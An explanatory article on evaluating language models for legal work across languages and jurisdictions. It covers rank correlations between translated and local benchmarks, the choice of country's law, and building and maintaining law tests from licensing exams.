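Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs are in the same order on both tests, and one pair, A and B, is reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

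τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The Korean scores are 25 to 32 points lower than the translated ones, but tau doesn't reflect that gap because it measures only order. It also counts every pair of models equally, so a tau of 0.8 looks good even though the firm would buy A although B knows more Korean law.

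A high tau doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing, because strong models do well on almost everything. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of .80 between IFEval, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests its understanding of emotions. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the average rank correlation between benchmarks was .79 and every pair was positively correlated, although the benchmarks ranged from academic questions to banking tasks. (That figure uses Spearman's coefficient, which usually comes out higher than tau for the same rankings.)

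*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a correlation of .84 between accuracy on Global-MMLU and a score for cultural sensitivity, across ten models in ten languages. The correlation fell to .23 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so most of it came from some models being better overall and some languages being easier overall.

### Seven translated tests beside local ones

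In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues tested 29 publicly downloadable models with 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They paired local tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages with DeepL translations of about 2,800 MMLU questions, spread almost evenly over the benchmark's 57 subjects.

| Local test | Content | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau | Shared top five | Shared top three |
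|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health licensing exams | 545 | 14% | .89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 1,614 | 45% | .88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Academic and professional exams | 534 | 69% | .87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A public broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 86% | .85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | .82 | 3 | 1 |
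| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Academic and professional exams | 224 | 17% | .72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 1,292 | 98% | .51 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 labeled the questions for cultural sensitivity. On a sample of 500 local questions, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 90.6% of the time, and its mistakes more often overstated sensitivity than missed it.

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ties aside, a tau of .89 means the two tests rank about 22 pairs in opposite orders, and a tau of .51 means they do so for about 100.

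The choice of models makes a high tau likely. Thellmann and colleagues group them by size into sets of 7, 8, 7 and 7, which gives 91 pairs of similar size and 315 pairs of different sizes. If the larger model always won on both tests, and the translated test predicted the local winner between models of similar size no better than chance, tau would still be about 315/406, or .78. Real models don't rank so strictly by size, but the calculation suggests that a tau of .82 on the Danish citizenship tests is weak evidence that translated MMLU measures knowledge of Denmark.

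The last column of the table matters more to a buyer. On Skolprov, the same five models scored highest on both tests, but only one model was in the top three on both. Ties aside, that is the smallest possible overlap, because any two sets of three drawn from the same five models share at least one. Two sets drawn at random would share 1.8 models on average.

Chance could explain much of this, because leading models often score close together. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), an 899-question knowledge test, can't reliably separate models less than about 2 points apart. The smallest gap a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of questions, so it would be about 2.6 points for Skolprov's 545 questions and 5 points for a Korean bar exam's 150.

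### What the translated score adds

To separate the translated test's own contribution from general strength, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two regressions for each pairing. A regression finds the weights that best predict one number from others. The baseline predicts a model's local score from its size and its reading score:

local = *a* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading

The reading score comes from Belebele, a test with the same passages and questions in many languages. Each answer is in the passage, so the score mostly reflects command of the language. The extended regression adds the translated MMLU score:

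local = *a* + *b*₁ × log(size) + *b*₂ × reading + *b*₃ × translated

For two models with the same size and reading score, *b*₃ is the expected difference in their local scores for each point of difference on the translated test. It was 1.06 for Skolprov, so a model 10 points ahead on translated MMLU was likely to be about 10.6 points ahead on the Swedish exams. It was 0.31 for the Danish citizenship tests, where the same model would be expected to lead by about 3 points. For SwedishFacts it was 0.14, with a margin of error that includes zero.

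The table shows how much of the variation in local scores each regression explains. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's partial correlations, gives the share of the baseline's unexplained variation that the translated score explains.

| Local test | Baseline | With translated score | Share of the remainder explained | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | Robust |
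| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | None |

The paper's headline measure, the increase from the second column to the third, can mislead. SwedishFacts gains 3.5 points and Exam-ET only 2.5, but the baseline left just 4.6 points unexplained on Exam-ET.

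An effect counts as robust if it is statistically significant, its margin of error excludes zero, and it stays significant when the researchers leave out any one of 17 model families, such as all the Llama models. The Danish result lost significance when they left out any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families. The Estonian INCLUDE result lost significance without Qwen, and its local scores are noisy because they come from only 224 questions.

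Parameter count is a crude measure of a model's strength. Two of the smallest models, bloomz-560m and Qwen3-0.6B, are about the same size but date from 2022 and 2025. The translated score may add information partly because it reflects such differences in quality, not local knowledge. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English MMLU questions to both regressions. The translated score remained significant for the same six pairings, and its weight for the Danish tests rose from 0.31 to 0.57. It was still not significant for SwedishFacts (p = .092). The translated score therefore adds information beyond the English score, although the controls overlap too much to show exactly what.

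A buyer may not care why a translated score predicts a local one, as long as it does so for the models on the shortlist. The study can't establish this for the Seoul firm, because it includes none of the leading commercial models and covers only European languages.

### What the pattern predicts for law

None of the seven local tests is a law exam, and law made up only about a twentieth of the translated questions. The study shows how well a broad translated test predicts scores on broad local ones, but whether translated American bar questions predict scores on a Korean bar exam remains untested.

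Thellmann and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a translated test is a better proxy the more its content overlaps with the local test's, as on the Swedish health exams, and a worse one the more the local test depends on country-specific knowledge. On that reading, law should do worse than medicine, because a Korean bar exam tests some of the same skills as an American one, but often different rules. Of the seven, the Danish citizenship test is probably the closest to a law exam, since it covers the country's institutions. Its result suggests that a translated law test would put strong and weak models in roughly the right order but would be little help in choosing between similar ones. The Korean scores that Hong and colleagues compared fit the prediction that law does worse, with a small gap in medicine and a larger one in law, but they concern score levels rather than the order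 of models.

Some results complicate the gradient. The Norwegian quizzes and the Lithuanian exams are full of local content, yet the translated score was a robust predictor for both. SwedishFacts, the clearest failure, is also the only one of the seven tests where a model has to write out the answer instead of choosing from options, so its weak result could come from the format as well as from the Swedish content. DeepL produced all the translations, and better ones might predict local scores more accurately.

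Because the translated answer key follows American law, a company that trains its model on Korean statutes could raise its Korean score and lower its translated one, making the two rankings less similar. The seven pairings hardly test this problem.

The closest evidence from law compares exams from different countries without translating them. *LegalScope* (2026) gave 28 groups of models questions from public law exams and then had them analyse real Chinese cases. The models' ranking on the cases correlated at .68 with their ranking on 603 American exam questions and at .70 with their ranking on 94 Chinese ones. This supports the most optimistic view of foreign tests, that they can rank models for local legal work about as well as local tests do.

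But the American set is more than six times as large, and longer tests give steadier rankings. The British exams (86 questions), at .55, and the Australian ones (78 questions), at .61, are a fairer comparison. Both correlations are clearly below the Chinese one, which suggests that local questions help, although 28 groups are too few to be sure. These correlations don't control for general strength either.

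### Do culturally sensitive questions change the ranking?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the 2,850 annotated Global-MMLU questions, then separately on the 792 culturally sensitive questions and the other 2,058. Compared with the full set, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately. Thellmann and colleagues, however, seem to have found that rankings hardly move. They also ranked their 29 models on sensitive and other translated questions, and the tau between the two rankings was .91 to .94 in every language.

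Most of the disagreement disappears when both results use the same unit. The published version of the paper by Singh and colleagues reports an average shift of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions, which sounds as if each model moved seven places. The figure is the total for all 14 models in a language. In Korean, six models moved on the sensitive questions, each by one place. This means that three pairs of neighbours swapped, out of 91 possible pairs, so

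τ = 1 − (2 × 3)/91 = .93.

On the sensitive questions, models moved a total of 7.3 places in the average language. That corresponds to between 3.65 and 7.3 reversed pairs, or a Kendall's tau between .84 and .92. On the other questions, they moved a total of 3.7 places, which gives a tau between .92 and .96. Rankings shift more on the sensitive questions, but only a little on either set. Among the languages with human translations, Chinese had the most movement, with 12 of the 14 models changing rank.

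Some of the extra movement would happen even if culture made no difference, because the 792 sensitive questions are a smaller part of the full set than the 2,058 others. If both were random samples, the gap between a model's score on the sample and its score on the full set would typically be about 2.6 times as large for the smaller one. Singh and colleagues could measure this effect by ranking the models on random sets of 792 questions. Thellmann and colleagues avoided the imbalance by comparing equal numbers of each kind, usually 741.

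The two sets also differ in subject. Humanities questions make up 23% of the full sample but 56% of the sensitive set, while science and mathematics fall from 33% to 3%. A model that is better at history than at algebra will rank higher on the sensitive set, whatever its cultural knowledge. The choice of models also matters. Six of the 14 that Singh and colleagues ranked are small and similar in size, whereas the other study's 29 are spread much more widely, so more of its pairs are easy to rank.

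Both studies compare parts of MMLU with each other. A model could keep its rank from one part to the other without knowing any Korean law, so neither result is direct evidence of how well models know it.

### When a ranking is enough

Anyone with a translated law test and a local law exam can test whether scores on the first can stand in for scores on the second. For a single purchase this isn't worth the trouble, because a firm that has run the Korean exam on all its candidate models no longer needs their translated scores. It can be worthwhile for a regulator, a benchmark publisher or a large buyer that screens new models every few months.

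1. Write down the decision that the score has to support, such as dropping weak candidates or certifying that a model reaches a pass mark. Freiesleben and Zezulka put this step first because broader claims need more evidence.
2. Choose models like the ones to be judged, and as many as possible. With ten models, two unrelated rankings can produce a tau of nearly .5 by chance. With 29, the figure is about .26.
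3. Run the translated law questions and a recent local law exam on every model, with the same instructions and scoring program.
4. Calculate tau for all the models, and again among those of similar strength.
5. Fit the two regressions. Many companies don't publish the size of their models, so the English MMLU score can replace it.
6. Repeat the regressions without each model family in turn, and the whole test when a new generation of models appears.

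If the translated score adds robust information, it can help shorten a long list of models. The nearest example involves embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. *MTEB-BR* (2026) compared the results of 55 such models on a multilingual leaderboard and on a test written in Brazilian Portuguese. One model ranked 3rd on the leaderboard and 49th on the Brazilian test, partly because the Brazilian test deliberately leaves out translated search tasks. Still, models from outside the leaderboard's top tier rarely led the Brazilian test, so the leaderboard worked as a first filter.

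Filtering models by translated score can keep a model that is weak in Korean law or drop one that is strong. Dropping a strong model is the worse mistake, because it will never take the Korean exam, whereas a weak model that is kept will be found out there. The cutoff should therefore be generous. On the Danish citizenship tests, a one-point difference in translated score between models of the same size and reading score went with a difference of about 0.31 points in local score. If the same ratio holds for law, a local gap of 5 points, about the smallest that a 150-question exam can detect, corresponds to a translated gap of 16. Models within 16 points of the highest translated score should stay on the list, along with any model that its developer trained on Korean law.

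| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Drop clearly weak models from a long list | Translated law scores, with a generous cut |
| Choose between close finalists | The same local law exam for each finalist |
| Judge a model trained on local law | A local law exam |
| Claim that a model would pass, or reaches a stated accuracy | A local law exam and its pass mark |

Finalists that score within about 5 points of each other on a single bar exam count as tied, and the firm can then choose by price or add questions from earlier years. The last row requires an absolute score, not just a ranking, because the best of several models may still be bad. In the five-model example, model B scores highest on Korean law but still gets 39% of the questions wrong.

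## Choosing the legal system when a language covers several

The Seoul firm can easily choose a local exam because a Korean-language bar exam tests South Korean law. A firm in Mexico City has a harder choice because a test labelled "Spanish" may contain questions from Spain, Ecuador or Cuba, and the label doesn't show which country's law the answer key follows. The German version of the gift question had the same problem, with one answer key for Germany and another for Switzerland.

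Even a simple legal question can have different answers in legal systems that share a language. The table gives the time limit for suing over a broken written contract when no special limit applies.

| Language | Limit in one place | Limit in another |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain: 5 years | Mexico: 10 years |
| Arabic | Egypt: 15 years | Saudi Arabia: 10 years |
| Chinese | Mainland China: 3 years | Taiwan: 15 years |
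| Portuguese | Portugal: 20 years | Brazil: 10 years |
| English | England: 6 years | India: 3 years |

### Country, area of law and date

The tester has to choose a country before choosing any questions, because a multilingual benchmark rarely represents the countries that share a language evenly. Romanou and colleagues collected 14,672 Spanish questions for INCLUDE-2.0, including 4,327 from Spain and 1,090 from Mexico. Half of the 9,459 Arabic questions come from Jordan and only 71 from Saudi Arabia. The Chinese set has 12,005 questions from the mainland, 405 from Hong Kong, 15 from Singapore and none from Taiwan.

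In a federal country, the area of law often determines whose law applies. In Australia, the federal parliament makes most employment law, while each state has its own tenancy law. A test of "Australian law" that covers tenancies therefore needs to specify a state.

The date matters because legislatures change the rules. The Spanish limit in the table replaced a 15-year limit in October 2015. Courts also apply old law to old events, so a court may decide a dispute in 2023 under the law of 2016.

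Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models choose the right version of a law. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half the new code. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right provision and the right version.

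Every model scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law ones. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied. When the researchers showed the models single provisions and asked which version each came from, the models answered 88% to 100% correctly. They could mostly identify both versions but applied the newer one by default. A mild hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14% to about 50% on old-law cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 only from under 3% to between 10% and 13%. A question should therefore state when the events happened, though some models will still apply the wrong version.

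### Taiwan and mainland China

Taiwan and mainland China have separate civil codes and courts. Two men can marry in Taiwan but not on the mainland. Most Chinese-language legal benchmarks use Simplified Chinese and test mainland law. The two earlier general tests from Taiwan contained only 279 and 1,890 professional law questions. TW-LegalBench, by Chen and colleagues, is much larger and has three kinds of task.

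| Task | Official source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Ministry of Examination papers, 2020–2024 | 16,493 |
| Essay questions with marking points | Exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, 2020–2024 | 117 |
| Predicting criminal judgments | Judicial Yuan court records, 2013–2024 | 14,325, of which 535 for testing |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions (81.0%), ahead of GPT-5 (76.7%) and the open model Qwen3-235B (69.1%). Claude did better on constitutional law (89.4%) than on administrative law (78.1%), which has far more statutes and changes more often.

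On the essays, five of the 13 models reached the pass mark for lawyers, and none reached the one for judges and prosecutors. Qwen3-235B scored highest, but that ranking is uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the essays instead of human examiners, and by their count GPT-5 fully covered 166 marking points and Qwen only 115.

Models did worst at naming the provisions that apply to a criminal case. Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small model trained on Taiwanese text, did best with 9.9% correct, though it got only 44.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. Chen and colleagues think the model had memorised court judgments. Of the provisions that Claude cited, 24% did not exist and 70% existed but did not apply. Sorting the inapplicable ones by country would show how many came from mainland Chinese law.

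The inheritance question that all 13 models missed shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has applied the wrong country's law. Mainland China's code has no rule like Taiwan's on advances and normally divides an estate equally, so the 11 models that chose NT$1.5 million gave the mainland answer. But halving the cash gives the same figure, so they may have overlooked Taiwan's rule without applying mainland law.

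Exam scores probably understate the trouble models have with laws that change over time. Scores hardly varied by exam year (Claude got 81.3% for 2020 and 80.1% for 2024), and Chen and colleagues suspect that examiners avoid recently amended statutes. A model could do well on these exams and still apply the wrong version of a law to a real dispute.

The script doesn't identify the legal system either, since Hong Kong and Taiwan both use Traditional characters but Hong Kong has a common-law system. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) presents a separate test for Hong Kong, partly because local vocabulary differs from the mainland's. The instructions in *SafeLawBench* (2025) are a good example for testers because they tell the AI model that it is an expert in Hong Kong law and explain that the territory follows the common law and has a legal system distinct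 from the mainland's.

### Portugal and Brazil

*LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of Portuguese law with 4,723 multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions in 31 fields. GPT-4o produced these from the open questions in 341 exams from the University of Lisbon's law faculty. They include 376 questions on international and European Union law, and EU law binds Portugal but not Brazil.

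*LegalScore* (2025) reports how many questions 12 models answered correctly on the first stage of ten Brazilian bar exams. That stage has 80 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 40. Three models appear in both studies. The Brazilian figures in the table are averages over the ten exams.

| Model | Portuguese law | Brazilian bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 84.5% |
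| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.8% | 74.1% |

Llama trails GPT-4o by 1.6 points on Portuguese law and by 9 on Brazilian law. The difference between the tests is a simpler explanation for this than Llama knowing less about Brazilian law. Canaverde and colleagues suspect that their Portuguese questions are too easy to separate the stronger models, and because about 12% of the answer keys in a small checked sample were wrong, 85% may be close to the highest score anyone could get. Scores can't be compared across the two tests for the same reason, so GPT-4o's 85% on Portuguese law and 83% on Brazilian law don't show that it knows the two legal systems about equally well.

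A model made for a country isn't necessarily better at that country's law. Sabiá 3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, averaged 74% on the bar exams, about the same as Llama, and got only 37 questions right on the earliest exam.

Brazil also has tests that go beyond multiple choice. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 105 essay and drafting questions from the second stage of the bar exam. Another uses exams for judges, in which the model must write a civil and a criminal judgment. Both test Brazilian law, so a buyer in Lisbon can learn little from them about how well a model knows Portuguese law, even if its answers are fluent.

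### English law, American law and the fifty states

American bar questions don't need translating for use in England, India or Australia, but their answer keys can still be wrong there. In the MMLU question about the father who promised to pay his son's debt, the answer marked correct is promissory estoppel. English courts generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defence, so the creditor couldn't sue on it. Australian courts have allowed it as a ground for a claim. An Indian court might enforce the promised gift without consideration if the aunt had registered her letter.

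Even within the United States, a bar exam's answer key can be wrong in most states. For example, a driver who is 60% to blame for a crash might sue the other driver over $10,000 of damage. The body that writes the multistate bar exam tells candidates to assume pure comparative negligence, which reduces her award by her share of the blame, to $4,000. Most states award nothing to someone who is mostly to blame, and a few, such as Maryland and Virginia, generally award nothing to anyone who is even slightly at fault.

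Curran, Sporne and colleagues (*Place Matters*, 2025) took 100 requests for legal help from Reddit, removed anything that identified a place, and gave each one to three models separately as a problem in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the laws, and counted an error as minor if the summary was still right in most respects.

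| Place | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

The design holds the problem and the language constant, so the differences come from the place, but they may not all come from missing knowledge. The forum's users are mostly American, so the problems may suit American law best. California also gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which makes the right source easier to name.

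Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about smaller jurisdictions because less has been written about them. The London results don't fit that explanation well, since England has more people than California, but the results within Australia do. Of the 33 answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39% had an error, compared with all 32 that cited the New South Wales state tenancy act. The models date from late 2024, so the error rates are probably lower now, but an evaluator still can't assume that a model good at federal law is good at state law.

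### Spanish questions from different countries

Romanou and colleagues examined whether being tested in Spanish helps models equally across Spanish-speaking countries. For each country, they subtracted accuracy on the English translations from accuracy on the Spanish originals, averaged over 22 models. The average difference for all Spanish-speaking countries was only 0.2 points in favour of Spanish. Five countries differed from that average by more than the margin of error.

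| Country | Questions | Benefit of Spanish, compared with the average (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 106 | +2.2 | +0.7 to +3.8 |
| Cuba | 380 | +1.2 | +0.3 to +2.2 |
| Bolivia | 834 | +0.9 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Uruguay | 85 | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| Panama | 40 | −4.6 | −7.0 to −2.0 |

For Panama, models did better in English than in Spanish. The analysis shows that one figure for "Spanish" can hide differences between countries, but it provides very little evidence about law because the questions also cover history, folk customs and other place-specific topics. A large benefit from Spanish doesn't mean high accuracy, because a model could score 30% in Spanish and 28% in English. Panama has only 40 questions, and with 16 countries in the analysis, chance alone would push about one country outside its interval. The instructions always named the country, so the results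 can't show which country's rule a model assumes when nobody names one.

The dataset labels each question by country and subject, so the Mexico City firm could pull out the Mexican law questions. There may be only about 75 of them, if law makes up the same share of Mexico's 1,090 questions as it does of the whole benchmark, about 7%. That would be enough to estimate a score of 80% to within about 9 points.

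### When nobody names the country

When a prompt names no country, a model can avoid choosing one. In Wang and Suresh's experiment with English and Chinese prompts, many replies compared countries or stayed general when the models had no special instructions. When the researchers required a single answer, the share of American models' replies that relied on one country's rules rose from 37% to 76%. A multiple-choice exam also requires a single answer, so a model can't hedge.

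Apart from China and the United States, no single place's rules were used in more than 1.1% of replies to Chinese prompts. The prompts were in Simplified characters, which favours the mainland, but a user in Taipei or Hong Kong who writes the same way would hardly ever get local law by default. Wang and Suresh suggest that legal terms in each language appear in training text mostly beside one country's institutions. Their experiment can't separate this from other causes, such as hidden instructions that companies add.

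Naming the country helps a great deal. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 legal issues and asks for the outcome of the same facts in China, California and Germany. When a 16-year-old buys an online membership, for example, the contract may need a guardian's approval in China or a legal representative's in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. When the question named one place, GPT-5.6 got 99.6% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 96.1%. These scores are inflated because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models had agreed on its answer.

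In a harder task, the models had to match conclusions from a pool to California, Germany and China. Llama matched all three correctly in only 27.6% of cases. It placed the Californian conclusion correctly 78% of the time, the German one 66% and the Chinese one 42%, so it often matched a plausible conclusion to the wrong legal system. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 86.9% of cases.

GPT-5.6's 43.7% seems to reflect a different kind of failure. Its score for each place alone was only slightly higher, at 47% to 51%, so when it failed, it usually got every place wrong. A model that swapped two countries would still get the third right. A problem with its answer format seems at least as likely as confusion about the law.

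### Asking with and without the country

The Mexico City firm can find out which country's law a model assumes, and whether naming Mexico corrects it:

1. Collect about 100 questions in Spanish for which Mexican and Spanish law lead to different options. An audit of answer keys produces such a list.
2. Remove clues such as currencies, agencies and the names of statutes, and state the date of the events.
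3. Ask each question three times in separate conversations: with no country, with "under Spanish law" and with "under Mexican law". Shuffle the options each time.
4. Count the answers that match Spain's key, Mexico's key and neither.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Country named | Matches Spain's key | Matches Mexico's key | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 22 | 20 |
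| Spain | 80 | 7 | 13 |
| Mexico | 31 | 52 | 17 |

The first row shows that this model leans towards Spanish law when a question names no country. It isn't an accuracy score, because such a question has no single right answer. Naming Mexico raises the Mexican answers from 22 to 52, so the model had learned some Mexican rules that it didn't apply until the question named the country.

The other 48 answers in the last row are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 16 would match Spain's answer, but the model chose that answer 31 times. It is still mixing up the two countries, and adding the text of the Mexican statute to the prompt might help.

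Asking each question several times also helps identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. Curran and colleagues did this ten times per question and found that the less often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to contain an error.

If the firm's staff won't name Mexico in their questions, the firm should also run the first version with a fifth option, "It depends on the country", or let the model answer freely. For a chatbot, asking which country the user means is a better reply than either keyed answer. A firm that works in several Mexican states has to name the state too, since each has its own civil code.

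When the firm compares models, it should keep the results for each legal system separate. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, averages Chinese and American law in its main ranking but also ranks models on each. A buyer who needs only one of the two should use that country's ranking.

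## Building and updating a law test from local licensing exams

A firm that can't find enough questions on its country's law, like the one in Mexico City, can build a test from a licensing exam. KMMLU-Pro is a useful example because Hong and colleagues describe how they made it and what it cost.

### Choosing an exam and getting the papers

The exam should cover the law that the firm's lawyers will ask about. Korea's bar exam suits the Seoul firm better than the labour attorney exam because 70 of its 150 multiple-choice questions are on civil and commercial law.

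The Korean government publishes the exam papers, and Hong and colleagues downloaded the PDFs from the official site for each licence. The PDFs come with the official answer keys, so nobody had to answer the questions again. A tester should use the final key, because Korea's Ministry of Justice posts a provisional key after each bar exam and invites objections before it settles the answers.

Hong and colleagues wanted KMMLU-Pro to use only the latest exam for each of its 14 professional licences, but the 823 questions they reused from earlier datasets include those for the bar exam. These may not be from the latest exam, so the Seoul firm would do better to download the newest bar exam itself. The dataset's terms also forbid commercial use and sharing altered copies, which is awkward for a law firm that wants to correct an answer key.

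### Converting the papers to text

GPT-4o turned the PDF pages into text but had trouble with tables and low-resolution scans. Hong and colleagues therefore hired 23 annotators, all with university degrees, to correct its output. The annotators rebuilt the tables and replaced images with descriptions, dropping a question if words couldn't convey what its image meant. They also dropped questions for which the official key accepts more than one answer, which usually happens because the wording is ambiguous.

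These rules removed very few questions from the law and accounting exams. KMMLU-Pro includes 208 of the accountancy exam's 210 questions and 198 of the judicial scrivener exam's 200.

The work took eight business days and cost about $14,000, at an average wage of $8.83 an hour. That is about $5 per question for all 2,822 questions, or $7 if the annotators worked only on the 1,999 that didn't come from earlier datasets. At those rates a 150-question bar exam would cost $750 to $1,050, though set-up costs more per question in a small project. Wages could be low because the annotators compared text with a printed page and didn't need to know any law.

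A single misread word can reverse the answer to a law question. About 15% of the 243,777 questions that Son and colleagues collected for the older KMMLU contain a negation, as in "which of the following is not correct", and the answer key becomes wrong if the conversion drops the "not". For KMMMU, Lee and colleagues had five native speakers check the converted questions and answer keys against the original pages. Checking the keys also catches errors where the software skips one question and shifts every later answer by one.

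Chen and colleagues, who also dropped questions with several accepted answers when using Taiwan's exams, suspect that examiners accept several answers when a topic is contested or the law has just changed. A test without these questions would therefore measure knowledge of recent amendments less well. The firm could keep them and count any officially accepted option as correct, but a guess would then succeed 40% of the time instead of 20% on a five-option question with two accepted answers.

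### Removing faulty questions

Son and colleagues gathered the questions in KMMLU automatically from websites where people post exam questions. Hong and colleagues later audited the benchmark's 35,030 test questions and found faults in 7.66% of them.

| Fault | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or ungrammatical text | 1,284 | 3.7% |
| Wrong mathematical or chemical notation | 846 | 2.4% |
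| Missing table, image or other information | 512 | 1.5% |
| Answer given away in the question | 42 | 0.1% |

Models scored higher on questions that gave away the answer than on sound ones, and lower on the other three kinds of flawed question. A simple text-matching rule found the first kind, but GPT-4o labelled the other three, so those counts are estimates.

The audit's four categories do not include wrong answer keys. A clearly worded question with complete information can pass even if its listed answer was never correct or is now out of date, so 7.66% is probably an underestimate of how much of KMMLU is flawed.

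Publishing a test and waiting for complaints doesn't replace checking it. Son and colleagues put KMMLU online for six months before they finalised it. Five reports led them to change 741 questions, but the later audit flagged 2,684.

KMMLU also contains duplicate questions, because related Korean exams reuse them. Hong and colleagues found that 5.36% of the test set duplicated other test questions and 5.46% overlapped with the training set, which Son and colleagues published for developers to use. For a model that would otherwise score 60%, memorising the training set could add up to 2.2 points (5.46% of the questions times the 40% it would have missed).

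The order of the cleaning steps matters because filtering out easy questions can raise the share of faulty ones. Models tend to fail garbled questions, so a difficulty filter keeps them. For KMMLU-Redux, Hong and colleagues filtered out the easiest 38.6% of questions before checking the rest for faults by hand. If 7.66% of the original questions were faulty and the filter removed only sound ones, the faulty share would rise to 12.5%. A law firm doesn't need such a filter, since it wants to know how a model does on an ordinary exam.

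Faults seem to affect scores more than rankings. Across the models Hong and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux was .995.

### Checking for contamination

Hong and colleagues looked for copied text by comparing n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. If a question shares long enough runs with a web page, a model trained on that page was probably trained on the question too. They flagged 1.88% of KMMLU as overlapping with the Korean part of FineWeb2. They found no matches for KMMLU-Pro in that data or in KMMLU's training and validation sets.

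Son and colleagues had judged contamination of KMMLU unlikely because the models they tested couldn't reproduce its questions. Both findings can be true, since a model may have been trained on a question, and even learned which option was right, without being able to reproduce the text.

The n-gram check misses reworded text. A 40-word question contains 33 runs of eight words, and changing every eighth word breaks all of them. A tutoring site's discussion of last year's bar exam could give the rule and the answer without triggering a match.

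Exam dates provide a better check, because leaked questions should raise scores on older exams. Chen and colleagues saw no such rise on Taiwan's exams from 2020 to 2024, but the comparison is informative only for models whose training data end partway through that period. GPT-4o's training data end in 2023, and it scored 67.1% on that year's questions and 66.1% on the next year's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and its training data could include all five years of exams, so its steady scores are little evidence either way.

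Korea holds its bar exam every January. If the Seoul firm tests its candidate models on the new questions within weeks, models released before the exam cannot have trained on them.

### Recording the date of the law

A correct answer key can become wrong when the law changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email ten days later, claiming hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required the objection in writing with a handwritten signature, so the email would have been invalid. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only text form, so an email is enough.

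A 2023 exam question that gave no date for these facts would have "invalid" as its answer. Scoring against that answer would penalize a model for knowing the current rule and reward outdated knowledge. If the question said the events took place in February 2024, the original answer would be correct again.

Answer keys go out of date slowly at first. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked a Thai benchmark of 3,729 civil and commercial law questions that they had built on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched current law. At that rate, a 150-question exam with one citation per question would have three or four outdated citations after two years.

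A question that cites an outdated law can still have the right answer. The new Thai benchmark has 759 questions that rely on amended sections, and in 331 of them the amendment changed only the wording. For example, a section on divorce used to divide marital property equally between "the man" and the woman and now divides it equally between the spouses, so the answer stays the same. But legislators removed the protection of some buyers by changing a single cross-reference in a section of the Bankruptcy Act. Software can list the questions whose statutes have changed, but a lawyer has to read them to tell whether the answers have changed too.

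Most published legal tests don't record enough information to be kept up to date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53, of which 10 give a date for every question and 9 identify the version of the statute. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, mostly Swiss, warns that some of its answers may be outdated and leaves a method for finding and updating them to future work.

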